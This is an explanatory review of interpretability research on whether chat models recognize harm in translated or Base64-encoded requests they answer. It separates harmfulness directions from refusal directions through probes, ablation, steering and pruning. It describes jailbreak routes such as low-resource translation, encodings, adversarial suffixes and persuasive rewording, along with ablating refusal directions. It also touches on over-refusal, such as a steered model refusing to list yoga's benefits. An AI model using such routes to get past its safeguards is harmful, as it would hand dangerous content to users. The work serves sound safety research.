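# Whether language models recognize harm in encoded and translated requests that they do not refuse

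## What does it mean for a model to recognize a harmful request?

Safety training teaches large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse harmful requests, but it does not carry over evenly to every form a request can take. A model may refuse a request in plain English and then answer the same request in Zulu, or in an encoding such as Base64, which reversibly turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The answer alone does not show whether the model failed to represent the request as harmful or did so but still did not refuse. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) treats these as separate failures that need different repairs. A model with no usable representation of harm in a language has to learn one, whereas a model that already has one may only need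 an adjustment to how it acts on that representation.

Reports of the pattern go back to 2023. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, attributed it to "mismatched generalization". A model learns from a larger and more varied body of text than its safety training covers, so it can follow a Base64 request, for example, that it was never trained to refuse. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, tested GPT-4 on 520 harmful instructions in different languages. It engaged with fewer than 1% of them in English, 53% in Zulu, and 79% in at least one of four low-resource languages. They said they had shown how translation gets past the safeguards, but not why.

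Low-resource languages are those with little text in the training data. The cutoff varies by study. Aziz and colleagues call a language low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and high-resource if it makes up more than 1%. To learn why models don't refuse some encoded and translated harmful requests, researchers turned to open models, whose weights anyone can download, because they needed to examine the numbers a model computes between reading a request and writing a reply.

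### From text to activations

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may run to several thousand. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In every layer two operations change a token's vector. Attention brings in information from the tokens up to and including that one, and a small neural network (a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP) then processes the vector on its own. Each operation adds its output to the vector that was already there. In a notation close to that of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, with xᵢ for the vector at position i, one layer computes

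x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

new xᵢ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and they call its value at a given token and layer a hidden state or activation. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the last token into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a vector in the middle of a request contains no information about the words after it. A vector can reflect the whole request only if it is taken at the request's last token or later. Chat models place every message in a chat template, a set of fixed tokens that mark where the user's turn begins and ends and where the reply starts. The tokens between the user's text and the reply are called post-instruction tokens. A researcher who wants a single vector for a request can take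 it at the last token of the user's text or at a post-instruction token. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that harmfulness was most visible at the last token of the user's text and refusal at the last post-instruction token.

### Probes and directions

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from the model's activations, without access to the text itself. To build one for harmfulness, a researcher runs a few hundred labelled requests through the model, records the activation at a fixed layer and token, fits the classifier to the labels and tests it on requests not used in the fitting. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) compares probing to telling from a brain scan whether a person believes a claim. Many probes are linear, meaning that they compute a weighted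 sum of the activation's numbers and compare it with a threshold. According to the survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021), one reason to keep probes simple is that a more complex probe may infer features that the network itself does not use.

The simplest linear probe requires only two averages. Take the mean activation over a set of harmful requests, subtract the mean over a set of harmless ones, and divide by the length of the result:

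v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

This is the difference-in-means method, and v is a harmfulness direction, a line through activation space along which the two groups separate. Projecting a new request's activation h onto v gives its harmfulness score:

s = h · v

If activations had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones, v would be (1, 0), and a request at (2.5, 4) would score 2.5.

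The vector v does not necessarily represent harmfulness. The two sets of requests may also differ in vocabulary, in length, or in whether the model is about to refuse, and v reflects every such difference. Arditi and colleagues took the same difference of means at the post-instruction tokens, kept the candidate that best controlled refusal when they added or removed it, and called it a refusal direction. Aziz and colleagues took theirs at the final token and called it a harmfulness direction. The name is weak evidence of what a direction represents, so one has to check which token position it came from and how it was tested.

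The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the probability that it scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. For example, three harmful requests with scores of 5, 4 and 2 and three harmless ones with scores of 3, 1 and 0 make nine pairs. The harmful request scores higher in eight of them, so the AUROC is 0.89. AUROC doesn't depend on where the threshold is set, but the threshold matters a good deal across languages. A probe might score English requests 8 to 10 if harmful and 1 to 3 if harmless, but Khmer requests 4 to 5 if harmful and 0 to 1 if harmless. Its AUROC would be 1.0 in both languages, but a threshold of 6, which is sensible for English, would flag no Khmer requests.

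A probe only reads. To find out whether a direction affects behaviour, researchers change the activations while the model runs. Steering adds some multiple λ of the direction, and ablation removes whatever component the activation has along it:

steering: h′ = h + λv

ablation: h′ = h − (v · h)v

In the two-number example, ablation turns (2.5, 4) into (0, 4). Arditi and colleagues tested both ablation and addition on 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. Ablating the refusal direction sharply lowered refusal of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, giving the reason that yoga can be dangerous.

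### Four combinations

A probe may or may not classify a harmful request as harmful, and the model may or may not refuse it, which gives four combinations. The counts below are for an invented set of 100 harmful requests in some language, of which a probe flags 90 and the model refuses 44.

| Probe's reading | Model's reply | Interpretation | Possible count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | Recognition and behaviour agree | 34 to 44 |
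| Harmful | Does not refuse | Recognized but unrefused | 46 to 56 |
| Harmless | Refuses | Some other cue set off the refusal, or the probe erred | 0 to 10 |
| Harmless | Does not refuse | Harm unrecognized, or the probe erred | 0 to 10 |

The two totals limit the possible values of the four counts but don't determine them. If all 44 refusals were of flagged requests, there would be 46 flagged requests that the model did not refuse. If ten of the refusals were of requests the probe missed, that number would rise to 56. Aziz and colleagues report a real cross-tabulation for harmful requests in six low-resource languages, though only for models running under their own intervention to restore refusal. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, their classifier flagged 84.5% of the requests and the model refused 62.6%. Those totals imply that at least 21.9% were flagged but not refused, and the direct count was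 25.3%.

The figure of 90 out of 100 harmful requests means little without knowing how many harmless requests the same probe flags at the same threshold, because a probe that flagged everything in the language would catch all 100. Harmless requests have a separate grid, where the problem is over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request.

A reply that is not a refusal need not be a harmful answer, because the model may have failed to understand the request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) describes a test in which models of 3 to 14 billion parameters had to summarize in English the harmful goal of a request. They recovered 99.2% of the goals from English requests but only 10.0% to 48.4% from requests in four lower-resource languages. In the same study, an audit of the models' non-harmful answers found that refusals made up 70.1% of them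 in English but 23.3% to 60.8% in six other languages, where outright failures made up a larger share than in English. Yong and colleagues had earlier labelled such replies "unclear", a category that covered two thirds of GPT-4's replies in Hmong. In some replies in low-resource languages, GPT-4 took a request for a computer script to mean a script for the stage. A study that sorts replies only into refusals and everything else will count these misunderstandings as compliance.

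### Decodable, used, believed

Saying that a model recognizes a harmful request can mean three things. The weakest claim is that harmfulness is decodable, meaning that a probe can recover it from the model's activations. A probe alone supports only this claim. A stronger claim is that the model uses this information, so that its reply depends on it. The strongest is that the model believes the request is harmful.

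Researchers have long been concerned that a model may not use the information that probes can decode from its activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews probing studies from 2016 to 2019 that found many kinds of information in activations, and it urges care about what to conclude from that information's presence. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) tests this in a small transformer that processes sequences of brackets. Probes could read three variables from the model: how deeply the brackets nest, a measure of distance, and which open bracket is on top of the stack and so has to close next. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on the task, which indicates that the model barely used them. Blocking attention to the top of the stack made performance collapse.

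In a full-sized chat model, too, much of what a probe read had little to do with what the model did. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-2-9B-Instruct answer "True" or "False" to factual statements under an instruction to deceive. They split its activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that approximates an activation as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands. They then ranked the features by how closely each aligned with a truth probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high in both flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The experiment tested truth, not harm, and the probe's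 direction as a whole does influence the model.

A probe can also mislead by memorizing particular words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard check for this, a control task that gives words random labels and measures how well the probe predicts them. A probe may also track a property that merely accompanied the intended one in the training examples. *Representation in large language models* (2025) raises this problem and adds that a probe's success is good evidence that some information is present, but its failure is poor evidence that the information is absent. A probe's failure to flag a request is therefore weak evidence that the model missed the harm.

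Evidence that a model uses a harmfulness direction has to come from interventions, and it matters which requests they cover. When Aziz and colleagues removed their harmfulness direction during requests in high-resource languages, refusal fell steeply, which is good evidence that the direction contributes to refusal in those languages. This doesn't show that the direction affected the model's response to a Khmer request that it answered. Adding the direction during such a request can cause a refusal, which shows that later layers respond to a stronger signal but leaves open what effect the weaker, naturally occurring signal had.

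As for belief, Zhao and colleagues use the word for a score. At the last token of the user's text they compare the activation with the average harmful and the average harmless one by cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way, and then average the difference over all L layers:

Δ_harmful = (1/L) Σ [cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless)]

Zhao and colleagues count a positive value as a belief that the request is harmful. This defines belief as a position in activation space, which is close to decodability, although they also support the definition with steering experiments. Herrmann and Levinstein, who write about truth, require more of a belief-like representation. Their criteria are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and a representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree. For harmfulness, accuracy would mean that the scores match the labels,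 and coherence would mean that rewording a request changes its score only as much as it changes the meaning. Uniformity would require the same direction to work across topics and languages. AUROC on one set of requests is relevant to accuracy but much less so to the other three criteria. A recognized but unrefused request fits the use criterion worst, because its score is high but the refusal it should have helped to produce is missing.

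## Are harmfulness and refusal represented separately?

A model can recognize a harmful request without refusing it only if its activations represent harm separately from its decision to refuse. The best-known early result on refusal did not establish whether models do this. In each of 13 chat models, Arditi and colleagues found an activation direction that controlled refusal. But they computed it by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so it could equally have been the model's representation of harm.

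### What the refusal direction might stand for

Chat models refuse nearly all plainly worded harmful requests and hardly any harmless ones, so a difference of means between 128 instructions of each kind can't separate harm from refusal. Choosing the candidate direction that best controlled refusal doesn't separate them either, because a harm signal that causes refusals could pass the same test. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that they named the "refusal direction" for its effect and that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead.

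Later work often dropped the caveat. According to Zhao and colleagues, researchers commonly assumed that the refusal direction encodes harmfulness, and some interpreted ablating it as making the model think a request is harmless. If that assumption were right, a model could hardly recognize a request as harmful without refusing it. A model that answered the request would have a low value along the direction, which would mean it had missed the harm.

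One early finding did not fit the assumption well. Arditi and colleagues studied an adversarial suffix, a seemingly nonsensical string, found by optimization, that stops a model from refusing. They tested only one model, Qwen 1.8B Chat, and one suffix. They gave the model 128 harmful instructions with the suffix, with random text of the same length, and with nothing added. The suffix lowered the activation's similarity to the refusal direction to about the level seen for harmless requests, while random text left it high. Andy Zou and others had earlier found that such suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness, and Arditi and colleagues noted the conflict. The two results could both be right if the groups measured different things.

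### Two token positions

Zhao and colleagues tried to separate harmfulness from refusal in Llama 2 Chat 7B, Llama 3 Instruct 8B and Qwen2 Instruct 7B. They first removed the post-instruction tokens from the chat template, so that each model began its reply right after the last token of the request. Refusal of harmful instructions fell from 100% to 85.3% on Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% on Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% on Qwen2. The activation at the last token of the request can draw on the whole request, so missing information does not explain the drop. Zhao and colleagues inferred that the models may form their refusal signal only once they process the post-instruction tokens.

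The results don't fully support that inference. Most refusals remained after the change, and a model that learned to refuse inside a complete template may behave differently in any incomplete one. Zhao and colleagues also counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", and they treated every other reply as acceptance, whether or not it answered the request. One of their printed examples, a reply to a request about manipulating people, opens with a discussion of magicians.

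To separate harmfulness from refusal, they next tested requests that the model had handled wrongly, which were harmful ones it accepted and harmless ones it refused. At each layer, they used cosine similarity to check whether the activations for these requests were closer to the average for refused harmful requests or the average for accepted harmless ones. An accepted harmful request should be closer to the first average if activations group by harmfulness, and closer to the second if they group by refusal.

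| Request | Closer to, at the last token of the user's text | Closer to, at the last post-instruction token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful requests | Accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

The pattern reversed between the two positions in all three models, though in Llama 2 the sorting by refusal appeared only in later layers. An appendix extends the comparison to every position from two tokens before the end of the user's text to the end of the template. The last token of the user's text was the only position where both kinds of mishandled request fell on the side that matched their harmfulness.

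The refused harmless requests may have landed near the average for accepted harmless requests partly because they share a style. The refused ones came from XSTest, a set of innocent questions with alarming words in them, such as how to "strangle" financial options, and the average also drew on XSTest. A shared style cannot fully explain the result, because the same requests moved to the other side at the later token.

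The pattern is also an average over many requests. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that classifies individual requests by the sign of their harmfulness score. Among the harmful requests that each model accepted, it labelled 93.9% as harmful on Llama 2, but only 59.3% on Llama 3 and 54.6% on Qwen2. By this measure, more than 40% of the harmful requests that the two newer models answered did not count as recognized. These figures depend on the threshold of zero. Zhao and colleagues said that a different threshold might work best, but they did not estimate it.

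### How much a low cosine shows

Zhao and colleagues derived two directions from the same averages. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the averages for harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the user's text, and the refusal direction is the difference between the averages for refused and accepted requests at the last post-instruction token. On Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions averaged about 0.1, an angle of roughly 84 degrees. For comparison, the activations of new requests that the model refused had an average similarity of 0.57 to the refusal direction, and those of requests it accepted averaged −0.14.

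A low cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions is weaker evidence of separate representation than it seems, because the two directions come from different tokens. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, measured how many dimensions activations effectively use in four open models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. The number was between 9 and 15 at the template token where the model is about to reply, but above 33 at tokens inside the content in the three models for which the paper reports it. Directions from such different regions of activation space tend to be nearly perpendicular whatever they represent, so Reblitz-Richardson calls this kind of separation "architecturally favored". A fairer baseline for the figure of 0.1 would be the cosine between directions for an unrelated property, such as the request's topic, taken from the same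 two tokens.

Perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that removing one direction can affect another perpendicular to it, because later layers transform the altered activations nonlinearly. They therefore count two directions as independent only if intervening on either leaves the other unaffected. Zhao and colleagues' directions are unlikely to meet that standard, and they don't need to. If a model refuses because it has recognized harm, changing the harmfulness signal should change the refusal signal too.

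Steering results are consistent with separate representations of harmfulness and refusal. When Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction to harmless requests at layer nine, Llama 3 refused up to 94% of them. Adding the refusal direction instead, at layer eleven, made it refuse 100%. On Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction was much less effective than the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on a model's harmfulness signal, but that this signal is not always enough to cause a refusal. These results alone could also mean that the harmfulness direction is a weaker version of the refusal direction.

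### The reply-inversion test

To rule that out, Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which a model that represented a request as more harmful would reply differently from one that was more inclined to refuse. After each request, they added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A model that represents a request as harmful would ordinarily refuse, but here it should answer "Certainly", which usually begins a compliant reply.

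The table gives the results for the two directions.

| Request | Change to the activations | Answer to the harm question |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | "No" |
| Harmless | Harmfulness direction added | Shifts towards "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Refusal direction added | Mostly remains "No" |
| Harmful | None | "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Harmfulness direction subtracted | Shifts towards "No" |
| Harmful | Refusal direction subtracted | Mostly remains "Certainly" |

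Subtracting the refusal direction from harmless requests also tended to produce "Certainly". If the direction encoded harm, subtracting it should have made "No" more likely. The result makes sense if the direction mainly promotes words used in refusals, including a plain "No".

The inversion test is better evidence than the clustering. The clusters show that activations vary with harmfulness, but the model might never use that information. In the inversion test, the researchers changed the activations and the model's answer about harm changed too. If the direction they added were only a weaker refusal direction, it would have pushed the answer towards "No". If it only made the model more agreeable, that would explain "Certainly", but not why the model refused ordinary requests when Zhao and colleagues added it. An internal signal for harm explains both results.

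However, the two interventions differed in where they were applied as well as in which direction they added. Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the appended question. The refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they added it to all the input tokens, including the post-instruction tokens. A further experiment partly addresses this problem. They computed the difference between harmful and harmless requests at several token positions and added each resulting direction to the same tokens before the question. On both Qwen2 and Llama 3, the direction from the last token of the user's text was the most effective at changing "No" to "Certainly".

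The models also sometimes ignored the question and answered the original request, so Zhao and colleagues varied the template's wording by model. The inversion results they describe are for Qwen2 and Llama 3, while the other piece of evidence, the cosine of 0.1, comes from Llama 2.

### Fine-tuning and persuasion

If harmfulness and refusal are represented separately, it should be possible to change one without changing the other. Zhao and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept harmful requests they had not seen in training, but their activations still marked those requests as harmful, and the harmfulness scores hardly moved even with the largest training set.

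In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned model's activations on harmless requests with those on harmful requests it now accepted, at the last post-instruction token. Adding the difference to harmless requests still caused refusal, though the effect shrank slightly as the number of training examples grew. The refusal signal therefore survived fine-tuning as well. If the activation at that token reflected only whether the model was about to refuse, two groups of requests that it now accepts should not differ along such a direction. This kind of fine-tuning may mostly change a later step between the refusal signal and the model's output. If so, the stability of the harmfulness score is weak evidence that harmfulness and refusal are represented separately.

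Jailbreaks separated harmfulness from refusal more clearly. Adversarial suffixes and role-playing templates generally made the refusal score negative, while the harmfulness score stayed high for some of the prompts. Persuasive rewordings, which present a harmful request as legitimate, sometimes made the harmfulness score itself negative. On Llama 2, the detector built on that score missed more than half of the persuasive prompts that had worked. By Zhao and colleagues' definition, the model treated those requests as harmless, so answering one would be a failure to recognize harm. The low scores could also mean that the rewordings differ in style from the requests used to compute the averages.

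### Refusal's dependence on harm

The three models Zhao and colleagues studied have 7 or 8 billion parameters and date from 2023 or 2024. They present the work as an existence proof and caution that their findings may not apply to larger models. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) later looked for the separation in a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, in which only some parts of the network process each token. At every layer, the change in activations that accompanied a refusal was almost perpendicular to the model's harm direction, with a cosine of 0.10 at most. The change was much larger in late layers than in early ones, with a length of 81.7 at layer 18 compared with 2.2 at layer 4.

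Reblitz-Richardson took two directions at the same token, where the reply begins, to avoid the problem of comparing different tokens. The first separated requests that the model refused from those it answered, and the second separated approving from disapproving moral judgments. Their cosine was 0.10 on OLMo-3-7B and 0.08 on Llama-3.1-8B, well below the 0.4 to 0.5 that chance could produce in such a narrow channel. On Qwen2.5-7B it was 0.32, and the separation was much less certain. Ablating the refusal direction on OLMo-3 reduced refusals from 25% to zero and left moral judgment nearly unchanged, at 0.73 compared with 0.75. Moral judgment is broader than the harmfulness of a request, so these results support Zhao and colleagues only indirectly.

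In the same paper, Reblitz-Richardson tested more directly what refusal depends on by copying part of the activation from one request into its match, using 42 matched pairs, and measuring how far the model's refusal and moral judgment shifted toward those for the source request. Copying a single harm direction shifted refusal about as much as copying a wider set of moral directions, while moral judgment kept changing as the set grew. This suggests that the decision to refuse is separate from the harm signal but takes it as an input. If so, a model could recognize harm in a request but fail to use that signal to refuse. The harm signal was not the only input, since about three quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral directions. The causal test covers only OLMo-3, and a smaller check on Llama-3.1-8B suggested that refusal in that model depends on moral content more broadly.

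The moral and refusal directions also seem to develop at different times. Reblitz-Richardson traced both through OLMo-3's training, using checkpoints published by the model's developer, Ai2. The moral directions had settled by the end of pretraining, before the model was trained to act as an assistant, and later training rotated them once, by about 40 degrees. The pretrained model had only a faint precursor of the refusal direction, with a cosine of 0.155 to its final form. Safety training appears to have added the refusal direction to a model that already distinguished moral content.

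### More than one refusal direction

So far "the refusal direction" has meant a single vector, and several papers question whether there is only one. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for refusal directions by gradient descent, an optimization method, instead of taking a difference of means. They looked for vectors with two properties. Adding more of the vector had to make refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it had to make the model answer harmful requests without affecting its behaviour on harmless ones. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families they found whole regions of such vectors, which they call concept cones. A cone consists of every combination

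r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero and at least one above it,

where b₁ to bₙ are perpendicular basis vectors. Any r in the cone controls refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues also identified refusal directions that passed their stricter test of independence, and concluded that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared refusals made for different reasons. A model may refuse because a request is harmful, because it lacks information, or because the task requires a body. They computed a direction for each of 11 such categories in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using template tokens after the request. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between pairs of directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, though some pairs were almost perpendicular.

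Adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. With strong steering, each made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the requests that it should refuse and at least 93% of those that it should answer. The wording of the refusals varied. One direction produced replies that stressed the model was not human, and another produced brief expressions of confusion. But removing a single category's direction from Gemma overturned no more than 14.1% of refusals across a test set that mixed all the categories, whereas removing a direction computed from a mixture of categories overturned 81.1%. Joad and colleagues conclude that the types of refusal share a common core and differ in further components. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports something similar for two categories of refusal in the same model. The directions for the two categories were about 75 degrees apart, and moderate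 steering along one changed the vocabulary of a refusal without changing the decision to refuse.

Harmfulness also has more than one direction. Zhao and colleagues computed separate directions for different categories of harm on Qwen2. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with those for the other categories, compared with 0.89 for its refusal direction. They then repeated the inversion test on harmful requests from that category, subtracting various harmfulness directions and measuring how often the model answered "No". It did so for 100% of requests when they subtracted the category's own direction or the one for adult content. The figure was 32% for the political campaigning direction and 52% for the average over all categories.

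The figure of 0.89 is compatible with Joad and colleagues' lower cosines, because Zhao and colleagues compared only refusals of harmful requests, while Joad and colleagues included refusals that had nothing to do with harm. Both results are consistent with a distinction between harmfulness and refusal, but they affect how to interpret a low score. A request may score low along one refusal direction while another component of refusal remains active. It may also score low on a general harmfulness direction because its kind of harm was rare in the examples averaged to compute that direction.

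### A separate mechanism for producing harmful content

A model that has recognized a harmful request and hasn't refused it must still produce the harmful answer, and that too may depend on a distinct part of the network. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, studied this by pruning, which means setting selected weights to zero. They collected harmful responses from models whose safeguards they had disabled and gave each weight W the score

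I(W) = W × ∂L/∂W, where L = −log p(response | request).

The loss L is low when the model is likely to produce the harmful response. Setting a weight W to zero changes the loss by about −I(W), where I(W) is the weight's score. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −2 has a score of −1, so removing it would raise the loss by about 1 and make the harmful response less likely. Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights with the most negative scores, except those that mattered most for ordinary tasks.

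Removing between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights (40,000 to 80,000 in a model of 8 billion) sharply reduced harmful output under several kinds of jailbreak in models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The models largely kept their performance on general benchmarks, with the biggest loss in following instructions. The pruned models could still identify harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. Conversely, pruning the weights behind refusal left harmful generation intact. Pruning weights chosen for one type of harm, such as malware, also reduced harmful output of other types, so producing harmful content seems to rely on shared components even though the harmfulness directions vary by category.

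The pruned models refused more often, even when Orgad and colleagues asked them only to detect or explain harm, so the researchers had to bypass these refusals to measure those abilities. When they prevented the models from refusing, harmful output stayed low and the replies were often incoherent, so the extra refusals do not explain the loss of harmful output. Fine-tuning on harmful examples restored most of the ability to produce it, which shows that pruning had not erased the underlying knowledge. Orgad and colleagues claim only that the pruned weights are necessary for harmful generation. The full mechanism must include much more, such as the model's general ability to write.

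### The missing test

Zhao and colleagues' experiments, including those in the appendices, contain no translated or encoded requests. Their jailbreaks wrap or reword a harmful request but leave it in readable text. The separation they found therefore shows how a model could recognize the harm in a Zulu or Base64 request and still answer, but not that any model does. An unfamiliar language or encoding might leave the harmfulness signal intact and interfere only with its use, or it might damage the signal itself. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded prompts, describes both possibilities and notes that refusal rates cannot distinguish them. The study tried to distinguish them with a probe transferred to the encoded text, but judged the attempt defective and withdrew it.

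## Do models recognize harm in translated requests that they answer?

Two studies of translated requests reached different conclusions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, concluded that models separate harmful from harmless requests less well in languages other than English, and that this weakens refusal. Aziz and colleagues concluded that models still separate the two but often fail to act on the difference. The choice of models cannot explain the disagreement, because both groups tested the chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their sets of translated requests also overlapped.

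### How far refusal falls

To build a dataset called PolyRefuse, Wang and colleagues took harmful instructions from three English collections and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and translated both into 13 other languages with Google Translate. They then gave each model 572 harmful requests per language, translated the replies back into English, and used a classifier called WildGuard to measure how often the model complied. Llama complied with 1.9% of the requests in English, 3.5% in German and 82.9% in Yoruba, which is spoken mainly in Nigeria. Qwen complied with 74.0% of the Yoruba requests and Gemma with 56.6%. In every other language, all three models complied with less than 30%.

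Yoruba alone can't represent low-resource languages. Aziz and colleagues added nine languages to the dataset, five of them low-resource, for a total of 23. Refusal of harmful requests averaged 87.9% in high-resource languages, which each make up more than 1% of Common Crawl, and 43.9% in low-resource ones, which each make up less than 0.1%. Languages between those cutoffs formed a middle tier.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, high-resource | Harmful requests refused, medium-resource | Harmful requests refused, low-resource | Harmless requests refused, low-resource |
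|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 9.8% |

Refusal rates differed widely between low-resource languages, which the averages don't show. Gemma refused 86.2% of harmful requests in Swahili, while Qwen refused 4.4% in Amharic. Qwen refused slightly more of the harmless Amharic requests, 5.4%. In Yoruba it refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones. Qwen's refusals in Amharic and Yoruba therefore barely distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so these languages are good cases for testing whether its activations distinguish them better.

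The refusal rates are uncertain. For Gemma in Yoruba, the compliance rate from Wang and colleagues and the refusal rate from Aziz and colleagues add up to 123%, although no reply should count as both. The most likely reason is that the two groups judged replies differently. Aziz and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge each reply in its original language, then had people check 600 of its judgments in the six low-resource languages. They agreed with 92.5% of them. In 32 of the 45 disagreements, GPT-4o-mini had counted a reply as a refusal and the human annotator had not, so the true refusal rates may be somewhat lower than those in the table. Another judge, PolyGuard, put Llama's refusal rate 38 percentage points higher in Japanese and 45 points higher in Korean, so some of Llama's apparent weakness in these two better-resourced languages may come from the choice of judge.

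The low-resource figures also include useless replies, because GPT-4o-mini was instructed to count a garbled or irrelevant reply as a non-refusal unless it clearly refused. *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of safety in African languages, describes the opposite error. A study that measures only whether the model helped would count a reply as safe even if it failed to help because it was incomplete or incoherent. *AfriGuard* found many such replies in its tests.

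Some evidence suggests the same gap exists in a closed model. *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and found refusal rates of about 90% in English and 35% to 55% in four West African languages. The test used only 14 prompts and measured only replies, so it doesn't show whether the model recognized harm in the requests it answered.

### Parallel directions and weaker clusters

Wang and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each language from activations at the post-instruction tokens, and found that the directions were approximately parallel. Ablating the English direction raised compliance with harmful requests in every language tested. Ablating a direction computed from German, Chinese or Thai raised compliance to around 90% or more in the other languages where the models had reliably refused.

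The shared direction also affected refusals in Yoruba. On Gemma, ablating the English direction raised compliance with Yoruba requests from 57% to 87%, so many of the refusals in Yoruba depended on it. Adding the English direction lowered compliance to 28% in Yoruba, but to zero in most other languages. A direction computed from Yoruba transferred poorly to other languages on Qwen and Llama, the two models that refused Yoruba requests least often.

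These results are mainly about refusal. Before averaging, Wang and colleagues discarded harmful requests if the model gave too little probability to starting its reply with a typical refusal word, so each direction came from requests that the model was inclined to refuse. The parallel directions show that refusals in different languages share a mechanism, but they don't show what the activations contain when the model answers a harmful request.

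The evidence on that point comes from how the requests cluster. Wang and colleagues measured the clusters with the silhouette score, which for a single request is

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance from that request's activation to the others in its own group, harmful or harmless, and b is the average distance to the other group. The score for a language is the average over its requests. A value near 1 means two tight clusters far apart, and a value near 0 means that requests are about as close to the other group as to their own. The table sets the scores beside the compliance rates.

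| Language | Llama: silhouette | Llama: complied | Qwen: silhouette | Qwen: complied | Gemma: silhouette | Gemma: complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.496 | 1.9% | 0.389 | 9.6% | 0.306 | 0.4% |
| German | 0.218 | 3.5% | 0.241 | 13.5% | 0.288 | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 0.227 | 11.9% | 0.196 | 14.9% | 0.283 | 3.1% |
| Thai | 0.241 | 10.0% | 0.214 | 21.0% | 0.276 | 4.5% |
| Yoruba | 0.317 | 82.9% | 0.288 | 74.0% | 0.230 | 56.6% |

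English has the highest silhouette score on every model, as Wang and colleagues say. Gemma's results fit their explanation well, since among these five languages its compliance rises steadily as the score falls. The results for Llama and Qwen do not fit, because on both models Yoruba has the highest score outside English and also by far the highest compliance. Llama complied with 3.5% of harmful requests in German and 82.9% in Yoruba, even though its score is lower for German.

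Wang and colleagues attribute the moderate Yoruba score to harmful activations that are compact but lie close to the harmless ones. This is plausible because the silhouette score compares the gap between groups with the spread inside them, so halving every distance would leave it unchanged. If they are right, the score would not reveal that the harm signal had shrunk along with everything else, so it is poor evidence about whether a shrunken signal causes the missing refusals.

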